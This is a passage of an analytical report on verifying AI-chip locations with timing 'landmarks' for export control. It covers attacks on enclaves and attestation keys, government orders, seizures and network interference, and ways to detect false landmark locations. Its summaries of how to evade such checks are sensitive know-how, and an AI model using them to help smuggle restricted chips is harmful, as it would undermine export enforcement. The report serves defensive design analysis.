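Small errors in a landmark's clock barely change the distance limit. Without any attack, Triad's clocks drifted by up to about 0.02%, which would change the 4,848 km limit for the chip in Shanghai by about 1 km. To make that chip look like the one in Tokyo, the landmark's clock would have to run at about a fifth of its proper speed.

A separate security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module, could supply the time and limit such distortion, since its owner can make it run only up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, the Shanghai chip would still get a limit of about 3,270 km and fail. But the module takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to supply a verified time, far too slow for this job.

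Newer enclaves that contain a whole virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect the time counter better. According to the *TriHaRd* paper by Bettinger and colleagues, they protect it even from a malicious hypervisor. But the protected area now includes an entire operating system, so there is much more code for reviewers to check and for attackers to search for flaws.

The host also carries all the enclave's network traffic. *Proofs of Data Residency* (Dang, Purwanto and Chang) describes how an SGX enclave relies on untrusted software for every operating system service. That software can delay or drop the landmark's messages. But if the program reads a protected clock before releasing its random number and again after receiving the reply, any interference in between can only lengthen the measured time. By tampering with the traffic, a hostile host could then cause false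 alarms but couldn't make a smuggled chip pass the check.

### Enclaves in hostile hands

All of this assumes that nobody opens the machine. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a server's memory and its socket. Enclaves encrypt their memory, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Both attacks exploit this regularity to extract secrets. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in the work, and Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of attacks of this type at under $1,000.

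The secrets an attacker can extract include the key that signs attestation reports. With it, they can run a landmark program that reports whatever times they choose and still send the back-end a valid-looking proof that the approved program is running. They may also get the landmark's own key if it is in the server's memory, which is a good reason to keep that key in a separate module. Attestation is therefore almost worthless as evidence for a landmark that an adversary can open undisturbed.

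The manufacturers don't plan to prevent this on current processors. AMD rules out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because the product isn't meant to resist physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Intel's older enclaves for consumer processors resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued them, partly because they were slow. When TEE.fail became public in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

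An attacker can sometimes defeat a server's attestation without opening its case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors. A landmark operator would have to replace affected machines or stop relying on their attestation.

An attacker could also buy a server of the same type as a landmark, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to pose as a properly attested machine. To prevent this, Sakurai proposes that the organisation sign a list of its own processors' identity numbers. Whoever checks the attestation then rejects any processor that isn't on the list. A key stolen from another machine fails, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to that machine's number. In tests on Intel's TDX, the extra check took about 5 ms, and it happens outside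 the timed exchange. The design explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so landmarks still need the locked cage.

In *SoK*, a survey of clock security, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) describe another physical attack, which works without extracting the enclave's secrets. Computers usually keep time with a quartz crystal, and someone beside the machine can change the crystal's frequency with a laser, leaving no digital trace. They argue that research has concentrated on attacks over the network and neglected physical attacks on the clock. If a landmark's crystal ran slow, the landmark would measure times that were too short and report them with a valid signature and attestation.

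### What hardening closes and what it makes dearer

| Way in | Defences | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Minimal software, prompt updates, key in a hardware module | Use an unknown flaw to have the module sign false times |
| Flaw in shared software | Minimal software, outside review | Use a flaw that the reviewers missed, on every landmark |
| Physical access | Caged rack, tamper sensors | Get in with the help of whoever controls the building |
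| Hosting company's administrators | Whole physical machine, or enclave with a protected clock | Move the server, delay its traffic or open the case |
| Operator's own staff | Two-person control, enclave, outside approval of the program | Bribe two people, or enter false coordinates together |

Hardening comes close to preventing only two of the attacks in the table. A good hardware module stops an intruder from copying the key over the network, and a modern enclave stops an administrator from quietly changing the program through the hypervisor. Both protections depend on the module and the processor having no serious flaws. Hardening only makes the other attacks harder, and the added difficulty may be small for an adversary who already has the server.

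Against a covert adversary, it may be enough for hardening to make a landmark more expensive to corrupt, because other ways of cheating also cost money. IAPS estimates that a private fibre line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Such a line might make a chip in Kaliningrad appear to be in Gdansk, so there is little point in making the Gdansk landmark far more expensive to corrupt than the line would be to use.

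Under an exclusion test, even a perfectly straight fibre can't bring the delay for a chip in Kaliningrad below the half-millisecond cut-off, so corrupting the landmark is one of the few options left. The chip's operator has most reason to spend money on corrupting landmarks whose report alone can clear a chip.

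## What can a government do to a landmark on its own soil?

Unlike a hacker or a briber, a government does not have to hide from the local police when it interferes with a landmark on its own soil. It can also use its courts, licensing offices and the companies that run its cables. Its main options differ in how they affect the verification result and how visible they are from abroad.

| Means | Likely result | Would outsiders notice? |
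|---|---|---|
| Secret order to the operator | False clearances or false alarms, for whichever chips the government picks | Probably not |
| Secret order to the hosting company | False alarms from delayed traffic; false clearances if the company can get into the server or move it | Perhaps, through a mistake or a short outage |
| Seizure of the server | Silence; false clearances later if the server comes back after someone has copied its key | They would see the outage but not the copying |
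| Longer or slower network routes | False alarms; wrong position estimates | They would see the change but not the motive |
| Closure or refusal of a licence | Silence | Yes |

### Secret orders to the operator

A government can get any result it wants by giving orders to the landmark's operator, whose staff control the program, the key and the recorded coordinates. Two-person control doesn't prevent this, since the orders bind both people. An enclave gives more protection if someone abroad decides which programs the back-end accepts, but the government can still make the staff hand over the server.

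How much a government can compel depends on its laws, at least on paper. The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is very broad. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", in the translation in WITA's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help directly and does not require a judge's approval. Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning, up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution, and the penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work are similar.

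The law doesn't define intelligence work or limit the help it requires to handing over information, so it could cover an order to report false times. Under Article 10, the agencies work both at home and abroad, and the law makes no exception for a Chinese company's foreign business. If a Chinese company owns a data centre in a third country, both Beijing and the local government may therefore be able to order it to interfere with a landmark there. Article 27 allows anyone to report or sue an agency that exceeds its powers, but an operator would have to take a complaint about a secret order to the authorities of the state that issued it.

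Democracies have comparable powers. Section 252 of the United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister order a telecommunications operator to take steps that the minister considers necessary for national security. The Act defines such operators so broadly that a landmark's operator would probably count as one. A judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve the order, and Section 255 forbids the operator to reveal it without permission. The judge's approval is a safeguard against abuse, but it doesn't help the people running a back-end abroad, who wouldn't be told about the order in either country.

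Malaysia, which imports many AI chips, regulates communications mainly through licences under its Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. Section 263 requires a licence holder to help the authorities, on written request, as far as is reasonably necessary to enforce the law or preserve national security. In an emergency, or in the interest of public safety, Section 266 allows the government to suspend licences, take temporary control of network services and take possession of customers' equipment. These powers seem better suited to closing or seizing a landmark than to making it report false results, although "national security" could be interpreted very broadly.

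### Orders to the hosting company

If a landmark's foreign operator has no staff in the country, the government has to approach the company that owns the building or rents out the server. Something similar probably happened in Germany in 2023 to Jabber.ru, the largest Russian service using the open messaging standard XMPP. Jabber.ru had moved its servers to Germany because of the risk of surveillance in Russia, and rented them from two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode.

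The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* describes how the service's administrator received a warning about an expired certificate but found no such certificate on the server. The certificate belonged to someone who was intercepting users' encrypted connections to the service. Researchers confirmed 90 days of interception and think it may have lasted six months, from 18 April to 19 October.

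Nobody has established who was responsible. ValdikSS, a pseudonymous researcher who took part in the investigation, believes a government forced the two companies to set up a lawful wiretap and considers a break-in at both much less likely. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also says Germany was probably responsible, alone or with other states, but that the companies may have complied voluntarily. Neither the companies nor Germany's domestic intelligence agency had answered The Record's questions by the time it published its article.

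German law permits wiretaps. According to *Intercepts and provision of information*, a page by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, the Code of Criminal Procedure allows interception only for particularly serious offences, and only if other means would be much more difficult or hopeless. A court usually issues the order. Several other laws, including the one that governs the domestic intelligence agency, also allow interception. But reading a landmark's traffic doesn't change the result of a location check, and it isn't clear that a power to read messages would also let the government falsify measurements.

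More worryingly, whoever intercepted the traffic had obtained a valid certificate for jabber.ru without the service's knowledge. Certificate authorities issue the simplest kind of certificate to anyone who appears to control a site, and someone who controls the site's traffic can appear to. A chip that accepted such certificates would accept a false landmark set up by the hosting company. To prevent this, chips could accept only certificates that the landmark's operator issues itself.

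The host government could still slow the traffic. An intercepting machine that added a tenth of a millisecond in each direction would widen the circle around the landmark by 20 km. The delay would not matter between Osaka and Shanghai, but in Gdansk it would use up a fifth of the half-millisecond limit and might cause false alarms.

To produce a false clearance, the host government would have to get into the server or move it. Cheap attacks on enclaves already exist for anyone who can open the server's case undisturbed, which a government can easily arrange. Outsiders might notice only a short outage. The jabber.ru interception was discovered because the interceptors let a certificate expire, a mistake a more careful team might have avoided.

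### Seizing the server

If the police seize a landmark, it stops responding and the operator soon notices. A government that wants false clearances would do better to take the server briefly and return it. China's intelligence law allows this. Article 16 lets intelligence officers enter restricted premises, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings and install their own equipment, provided that they return or restore everything afterwards.

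Officers could take the server offline for a few hours and copy a key from its memory. To observers abroad, this would look like a power cut followed by a normal recovery. The officers could then use the copied key beside a smuggled chip.

A sensor that erases the key when someone opens the case makes this much harder to hide, because the landmark can't resume work until the operator issues a new key. A good hardware security module also prevents anyone from copying the key. Officers could take the module and use it elsewhere, but the real landmark couldn't sign reports while they had it.

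### Interfering with the network

A government can also leave the landmark alone and change the routes to it. Russia gave itself explicit powers over routing in Government Decree 1667 (2025), on centralised management of the public communications network. Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* reports that a directive in force from 1 March allows the communications authority to reroute national internet traffic during a cyberattack or crisis. Other legislation shields telecommunications companies from responsibility for interruptions caused by the Federal Security Service, Russia's domestic intelligence agency.

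Governments can also slow a landmark's connections by accident. In April 2026 about 20 companies that own links between Russia and Europe signed a moratorium on adding capacity, according to industry sources quoted in Meduza's *Russian telecom companies agree to freeze expansion of international network links* (2026). It was meant to restrict VPNs, and the companies weren't told how long it would last. If traffic outgrows the links' capacity, congestion will lengthen any timed exchange that crosses them.

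In an exclusion test, slower routes can cause false alarms but not false clearances. Position estimates are more vulnerable because they rely on a calibration curve, which is fitted to the delays landmarks measure between one another. Suppose a government adds a quarter to the delay on every link out of the country during calibration, then lets a smuggled chip's traffic through at normal speed. The curve for a landmark in that country would match each delay to too short a distance, so the chip would appear too close. If the curve were a simple proportion, a chip 1,000 km away would appear to be about 800 km away. A back-end that uses the fixed 200 km per millisecond is not affected.

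Many companies and researchers constantly measure internet routes, so outsiders would quickly notice a large change. Showing that landmarks were the target would be much harder, because a government could attribute the change to a cyberattack, a damaged cable or its policy on VPNs.

### Closing landmarks, openly or not

The simplest option is to close the landmark or refuse to license it. Russia threatened to do something similar in 2014 to ground stations for GPS, the American satellite positioning system. Interfax's *Rogozin* (2014) reported on 13 May that Russia would suspend 11 of these stations on its territory from 1 June unless the United States agreed to host stations for GLONASS, the Russian equivalent. CIA and Pentagon officials had warned in November 2013 that GLONASS stations might be used for espionage, according to The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Threatens to Deactivate GPS Stations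 in Russia* (2014).

On 1 June, Russia restricted the use of the stations' data to the purposes in the existing agreements and excluded military use, TASS reported. The practical stakes were low because the stations served scientific research and made no tangible contribution to the accuracy of GPS, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Cracks Down on GPS to Win Spot for Glonass* (2014) explains. Even so, both governments treated measuring equipment on their soil as a security matter, and Russia used it to bargain. A country that hosts landmarks could likewise demand something in return, perhaps landmarks of its own in the country that wants the checks.

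A government may also silence equipment without announcing it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses sensors around the world to detect nuclear explosions. Russia contributes seven stations that test the air for radioactive particles and normally send their data automatically. On 8 August 2019 an explosion occurred during a missile test near Nyonoksa in northern Russia. The two stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days later, according to *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) adds that only two of the seven stations were sending data by 13 August, and that two more had resumed by 20 August.

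Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary". Russia didn't admit to switching the stations off, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) cites the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who calculated that five stations were extremely unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. Independent failures just after a nearby radiological accident are even less likely. The head of the CTBTO also linked the outages to the explosion.

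Outsiders noticed the silence immediately, but they still lacked the measurements. A landmark network would face the same problem, so its designers have to decide in advance what happens to a chip whose landmark has gone silent. If the chip passes, a government can unplug a landmark to clear every chip that depends on it. If the chip fails, honest owners suffer, and a dispute between two governments might shut down a data centre with region-locked chips.

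### Restricted countries and the best places to measure

An exclusion test doesn't rely on landmarks in China or Russia, the countries with the clearest motive to interfere, but a position estimate would benefit from them. If a chip answered a landmark in Shanghai in 1 ms, it would have to be within 200 km of that landmark, which would confirm a suspicion that it was in China. Brass and Aarne consider landmarks in China desirable for this reason, apart from the risk that the Chinese army could reach them. They also propose putting many landmarks near the place where a chip should be, which would require several sites in each city of interest. This would make most attempts to fake a location harder, but it would also cost more and give an attacker more landmarks to take over.

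Landmarks in China would probably be less useful than this suggests. A smuggler can delay the chip's replies to the Shanghai landmark, so even an accurate landmark might never record a short response time. A landmark could also falsely report a response time of 1 ms for a chip in Tokyo. If the back-end accepted that as proof of smuggling, the Chinese government could make any company it disliked look guilty.

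Near a border, the back-end often can't replace a close landmark with a safer one farther away. Berlin is about 530 km from Kaliningrad, so a Berlin landmark can rule out Kaliningrad only for a chip with a one-way time under about 2.6 ms. A chip in Gdansk, about 400 km from Berlin, would need 2 ms even over a straight fibre. That leaves about 0.6 ms for delays from cable bends and network equipment, and many chips that really are in Gdansk would fail. Gdansk therefore needs its own landmark, which Russian agents could easily reach. Poland's government has good reason to keep that landmark trustworthy, so the danger is a covert Russian operation rather than a Polish order.

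### How China reacted to the idea of tracking

China may not allow such landmarks on its soil at all. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned that US lawmakers had proposed requiring tracking in exported chips.

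Nvidia denied that it could access or control its chips remotely. Its chief security officer repeated the denial in a blog post in early August, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) linked to the summons. The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that building in a way to disable chips would help hackers. It accepts optional software for tasks such as monitoring performance, as long as the user knows about it and consents.

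Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a timing check needs neither a back door nor a way to disable the chip. Nvidia's denial is therefore compatible with landmarks that customers agree to use. The distinction doesn't seem to have reassured Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August the authorities had sent notices discouraging Chinese companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

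China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Either way, a government that objects to the mere possibility of tracking would probably regard a working landmark as foreign surveillance equipment. China's intelligence law would give it grounds to act, since Article 11 directs intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign organisations that endanger national security. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* finds signs in related regulations that China interprets such threats broadly.

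### Neighbours under pressure

China's objections could also affect landmarks in neighbouring countries. Nobody has publicly reported China pressuring a neighbour over a landmark, but it did pressure South Korea over THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar, China objected, could reach into its territory. After South Korea agreed to host the system in 2016, China restricted group tourism to the country, and Lotte, which had provided the land, had to close most of its supermarkets in China. South Korea kept the system but told China in 2017 that it was not considering additional THAAD deployments.

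A landmark matters far less than a military radar, and an ally of the United States would probably resist pressure over it, but a poorer neighbour of China that depends on Chinese trade might give in. Its government could delay a licence or ask the operator to leave, without falsifying anything. The network would then lose coverage near China's border, where it needs landmarks most.

### Importing countries

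A permitted country that imports many chips is a harder case, because there is no obvious reason for the back-end to treat it as untrusted. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually goes through a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another country that imported the chips legally. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months, after stopping in Southeast Asian ports.

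The importing country may gain from this trade, or may want to attract data centres and fear that strict checks will drive customers away. But if its government ordered a landmark's operator to falsify measurements and the United States found out, the United States could cut off the chips on which the business depends. Such a government would be a covert adversary, and it would probably rather neglect enforcement than falsify measurements. For example, it could fail to investigate a hosting company that had taken bribes, and later say that it had known nothing.

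Some importing countries also seem to want to enforce the rules. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involved chips smuggled to China. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. These measures make a deliberate policy of false clearances less likely, but they don't prove that either government would protect a landmark from its own officials.

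For some importing countries, the back-end can avoid this risk by using a landmark in a neighbouring country. Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur and nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A landmark in Singapore can therefore rule out Hainan and mainland China for any chip with a one-way time under about 9.9 ms. Light in a straight fibre from Kuala Lumpur would take 1.5 ms, so a chip that is really there could meet that limit even over a very indirect route. If the back-end cleared Malaysian chips only through Singapore, the Malaysian government could still cause false alarms by ordering the network slowed, but it could no longer use a landmark to get a chip in China cleared. The check would then depend on the government of Singapore being trustworthy, and many chips pass through Singapore too.

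## How can anyone check that a landmark is where it is said to be?

Using a Singapore landmark to clear chips in Malaysia helps only if the landmark is actually in Singapore. The back-end relies solely on the landmark's recorded coordinates, and attestation can't confirm them, so someone has to check them another way.

### Mistakes and lies

Much of the evidence on wrong location records comes from RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices that volunteers and organisations host for RIPE NCC, a regional internet registry. The network has over fourteen thousand devices, according to *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026). Hosts record each device's location by putting a pin on a map. Researchers often use the devices as landmarks, so they have good reason to check the pins.

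Some recorded locations were correct until the device moved. *Trust, But Verify, Operator-Reported Geolocation* (Izhikevich, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a device recorded in Germany that went offline for about three months. When it came back, it answered a server in Singapore in as little as 23 ms, which put it within 2,300 km of Singapore. The host changed the record to Brunei more than a year later. Another device's record was probably wrong from the start. It listed California for over three years and then Virginia, but the device's delays hardly changed, which suggests it had been on the east coast all along.

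Software can also assign a device the wrong location. When a host does not set a device's location, RIPE relies on data from MaxMind, a company that sells location data. Bellis (2025), who runs one of the internet's root name servers, asked a RIPE mailing list why 11 devices seemed to be in a lake in Kansas. The lake was MaxMind's default point for addresses it could not locate more precisely than the United States.

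A further problem is that landmark operators who rent servers may not know exactly where those servers are. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) studied servers that network companies open to the public for testing connections. One directory listed a server in London that its hosting company's own page listed in Sydney. Cloud companies may also describe their sites loosely. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Ye, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from 42 cloud servers and had to allow margins of 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about the servers' locations, which would be too wide to be useful in Gdansk.

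A landmark's host might lie about where the landmark is to win a contract, even if it has no wish to help smugglers. Companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs) have a similar motive. They route a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere and attract customers by advertising many countries, but it is cheaper to keep the servers in a few countries and lie about the rest.

An outsider can't tell from a single wrong record whether it is a mistake or deliberate. The response to a complaint is more informative. Bellis reported wrong pins to RIPE and saw 14 corrected within about a day, but someone who placed a landmark falsely on purpose has a reason to resist correction and to tamper with the check.

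### What a 500 km error does

Suppose a landmark stands 200 km from a restricted border, but its record puts it 500 km farther back, 700 km from the border. A smuggled chip is 100 km beyond the border and therefore 300 km from the landmark. Light in a straight fibre would need 1.5 ms to cover that distance, and the real route takes 2.5 ms. The back-end calculates

D = 2.5 × 200 = 500 km

When the landmark's location is recorded correctly, the 500 km circle crosses the border and the chip fails. The false record makes the back-end draw the same circle around a point 700 km from the border. The circle then stops 200 km short of the border, so the chip passes, even though it is 800 km from the recorded location and outside the circle that is supposed to contain it.

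The false record raises the limit from 1 ms to 3.5 ms. No chip across the border can meet the 1 ms limit over fibre, but many could meet the 3.5 ms limit. In general, a record that moves the landmark s kilometres directly away from the border gives a smuggler up to s/200 milliseconds of extra time each way.

An error in the other direction causes false alarms. If a landmark 700 km from the border is recorded as being 200 km away, an honest chip near the landmark has to answer within 1 ms instead of 3.5 ms. An error parallel to a long, straight border may have no effect.

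Slow replies can hide an error in a landmark's recorded location. *A landmark calibration-based IP geolocation approach* (2016) explains that a circle around the wrong centre misses the target only if the target is farther from that centre than the measured distance. A smuggled chip with a one-way time of 4.5 ms would get a 900 km circle, which crosses the border even when drawn around the false centre. The false record therefore does most harm when the chip replies quickly, and an exclusion test relies on quick replies.

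### How often records are wrong

Tor is a network of mostly volunteer-run relays that hide where internet traffic comes from. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) cites an earlier finding that 194 of 6,042 relays were not in the country listed in their database entry.

Before using RIPE Atlas records, Darwich, Rimlinger and colleagues (2023), in *Replication*, looked for devices that answered faster than light in fibre would allow if their recorded locations were right. They removed 9 of 723 anchors, which are larger machines that organisations host, and 96 of about 10,000 ordinary devices. Izhikevich and colleagues ran a similar check on the whole network in May 2024 and found that 197 of 12,903 devices had impossible recorded locations. About half of these locations were wrong by roughly 1,500 km or more.

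VPN servers did much worse. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) tested 2,269 servers from seven companies. The team timed connections through each server to RIPE Atlas landmarks, subtracted the time between their own computer and the server, and used the result to estimate the region the server was in. They called a claim false if that region touched no part of the advertised country. By this test, 638 claims were false, and 401 of those servers were not on the right continent. Another 989 claims were credible and 642 were uncertain.

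*Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found lower but still high rates in two more recent sets of VPN servers. IPinfo (2025), which sells location data and so has an interest in the result, found mismatches at 17 of 20 VPN companies.

| What the researchers checked | Wrong | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor relays, by country | 194 of 6,042 | 3.2% | Earlier work cited by Kohls and Diaz |
| RIPE Atlas anchors | 9 of 723 | 1.2% | Darwich and colleagues |
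| All RIPE Atlas devices | 197 of 12,903 | 1.5% | Izhikevich and colleagues |
| VPN servers, by country | 638 of 2,269 | 28% | Weinberg and colleagues |
| VPN servers in a browser experiment, by country | 48 of 221 | 21.7% | *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* |
| VPN servers in an address-lookup experiment, by country | 15 of 118 | 12.7% | *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* |

The RIPE Atlas figures are minimums, because the check finds only physically impossible records. Even so, the gap between about 1% and about 28% is probably real, and the most likely reason is that VPN companies profit from false claims. A professional landmark operator should do better than volunteers. But if each of 50 landmarks had the anchors' error rate, there would still be about an even chance that at least one record was badly wrong.

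Location errors also do more damage where devices are scarce. The only RIPE Atlas devices recorded in Lesotho and Eswatini were actually elsewhere. Weinberg and colleagues found that most of VPN providers' false claims about server locations involved countries where it is difficult to rent a server. A landmark network may need sites in such places to cover a restricted border, and its operator will have few hosts to choose from.

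Looking the server up in a commercial location database is a poor check. The five databases that Weinberg and colleagues consulted agreed with the VPN companies' claimed locations far more often than the team's measurements did, and the team suspected, without hard evidence, that the companies had influenced the entries. Ye and colleagues tested 113,655 internet addresses in August 2026 and found that 6% of them had an impossible location in at least one of two leading databases.

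### Timing landmarks against one another

Landmarks already time one another to produce calibration curves, and the same measurements can expose false records. The check has five steps.

1. Each pair of landmarks exchanges timed messages repeatedly, and the back-end keeps the shortest round trip.
2. The back-end calculates the distance d between their recorded places, in kilometres over the Earth's surface.
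3. It divides d by 100 to get the shortest possible round trip through fibre, in milliseconds.
4. If the measured time is shorter than that, the two records contradict each other and at least one must be wrong.
5. The back-end removes the landmark with the most contradictions, counts again, and repeats this until none remain.

Bellis noticed a device recorded in Tirana, Albania, that apparently got answers from Amsterdam in 4.1 ms. The cities are about 1,670 km apart, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 16.7 ms. At 4.1 ms, the device could have been at most 410 km from the server in Amsterdam.

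The landmark with the most contradictions is usually the one with a false record. If landmark A has a false record, it may contradict B, C and D, while those three agree with one another. A then has three contradictions and the others have one each, and all of them disappear when the back-end removes A. Darwich and colleagues filtered the anchors this way, then tested the ordinary devices against the remaining anchors.

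A cruder rule can flag many devices whose recorded locations are correct. In a 2017 study, researchers distrusted any two devices that shared a router but had recorded locations more than 100 km apart. When Izhikevich and colleagues repeated this check, it flagged about a quarter of the network because some 3,000 devices appeared to share one router. The flagged devices included one whose recorded location RIPE had confirmed.

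The check also depends on the assumed top speed. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues used 153 km per millisecond, the highest speed they found between any two RIPE Atlas anchors. Compared with the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond, this raises the minimum round trip between places recorded as 1,000 km apart from 10 ms to about 13 ms, so the check catches more false records. It could also fail an honest landmark with an unusually direct connection. The lower speed limit relies on the anchors' recorded locations, so a misplaced anchor could distort it, just as it can distort a calibration curve. The physical limit is safer for accusing anyone, except where traffic may travel by laser between satellites. For that case, Izhikevich and colleagues used the speed of light in a vacuum.

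### What the timing check misses

Small displacements often go undetected because real routes are slower than the limit. If the nearest honest landmark measures a round trip of 5 ms to the suspect, the suspect's recorded location can be anywhere within 500 km of that landmark without contradicting the measurement. More landmarks nearby make the check more precise. Izhikevich and colleagues found 74 wrong records in 2024 using only seven servers run by RIPE, and adding 170 machines around the world brought the total to 197.

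Added delay defeats the check more thoroughly. Suppose a landmark recorded as being in Osaka is really in Shanghai, and an honest landmark in Taipei measures a round trip of 12 ms to it. Osaka is about 1,720 km from Taipei, so the round trip should take at least 17.2 ms, and the measurement contradicts the recorded location. If the false landmark delays its replies by 6 ms, the measured time rises to 18 ms and the contradiction disappears. Measurements from an honest landmark in Tokyo would show no contradiction even without the added delay, because Shanghai is much farther from Tokyo than Osaka is.

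The remedy is to require a short reply time, as well as checking for times that are too short to be possible. If a trusted machine in Osaka gets a reply from the landmark within 1 ms, the landmark is within 100 km of it, and adding delay cannot fake this. One device recorded as being in Botswana answered a machine in Johannesburg in 0.33 ms, so whatever answered was within 33 km of that machine.

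The landmark must sign a fresh random number in this exchange, as a chip does, because another machine on the route could answer an ordinary ping (a test message) in its place. An operator could still leave a copy of the signing key in Osaka and run the landmark in Shanghai, unless a hardware security module holds the only copy.

Colluding landmarks can support one another's false records. They can report any times for their exchanges with each other. If their recorded locations are all wrong by about the same distance in the same direction, the distances between them hardly change. If three colluders each contradict one honest landmark, the honest one has three contradictions and each colluder has only one, so the back-end removes the honest landmark.

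### Locating a rented server from inside

An operator who rents a virtual machine may want to check where the hosting company has put it. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) describes a program that cloud customers can run on the virtual machine to estimate its location. The program picks about 15 widely spaced RIPE Atlas anchors around the advertised place and pings them. For each anchor, it looks up which other anchors have a similar delay to it, for example within 15% of the virtual machine's. The anchors that turn up most often are probably near the virtual machine, so the program pings those as well and calculates a weighted centre. It repeats the process from that centre until two successive estimates are less than 100 km apart.

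In the test, a computer on a campus near Paris stood in for the virtual machine. The researchers started the program from the true location and from 23 false ones, including Tokyo and Buenos Aires, and its estimates were wrong by about 22 km on average. Answering "Paris" every time would have done about as well, because the campus is 25 km south of Paris. When they removed the anchors around Paris, the error was 304 km with the true location as the starting point and averaged 164 km with the false ones. Even those estimates would expose a server on the wrong continent.

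For landmarks, the method seems best suited to catching a careless host. It uses ordinary pings, which pass through the hosting company's equipment, so the company could delay or forge the replies. Ider and Laurent leave tests against fast private lines, tunnels and tampering to later work. Whoever runs the back-end also has no reason to believe the result if they distrust the operator who runs the program.

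### Breaking the circle

All these timing methods check one recorded location against others. Weinberg and colleagues assumed the anchors' documented locations were accurate, and later checks found about 1% of them wrong. *Lost in the Prefix* (2026) still treats host-reported locations as correct, though it warns about the 1.5% error rate. Leung and Gasser, who work for IPinfo, checked the locations of other companies' servers using more than 1,300 of IPinfo's own, so their results depend on IPinfo's location records.

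The checks stop being circular if someone knows at least a few of the locations without relying on timing. Izhikevich and colleagues used 170 machines that they controlled, at exact coordinates they knew. A chip-tracking network could likewise start from a few well-secured sites, test nearby landmarks against them, and place chips at known locations as a further test. Confirming a landmark's exact location requires a trusted site close enough to get a quick reply from it, so a handful of sites would expose large errors around the world but could confirm exact locations only nearby.

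Physical inspection is the most direct way to confirm where a landmark is. A serial-number sticker is not enough to identify the server, so the inspector should disconnect it from the outside network and have it sign a fresh random number over a short cable. The visit proves only where the server was that day, so the inspector should also record its shortest delays to several nearby landmarks to help detect a later move. A move from Osaka to Shanghai, for example, would lengthen the delays to every landmark in Japan, and the operator couldn't shorten them again. A lasting increase after an outage would justify another visit, although a change of network route can look the same. The device that moved to Brunei had an outage followed by very different delays.

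At a staffed site, such as the operator's own office or a university laboratory, people would notice if the server disappeared. But staffing several dozen landmarks would be expensive, and an adversary can bribe employees. It seems more sensible to staff a few sites and use them to check the others.

Satellite positioning can provide an independent check of a landmark's location if the landmark has an antenna with a view of the sky. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered a free authentication service called OSNMA since July 2025. The satellites add short codes to their navigation messages and release the keys slightly later. A receiver with a roughly correct clock can then check that a message is genuine, because a forger can't compute a valid code before the key is public. This stops an outsider from forging navigation messages with cheap radio equipment.

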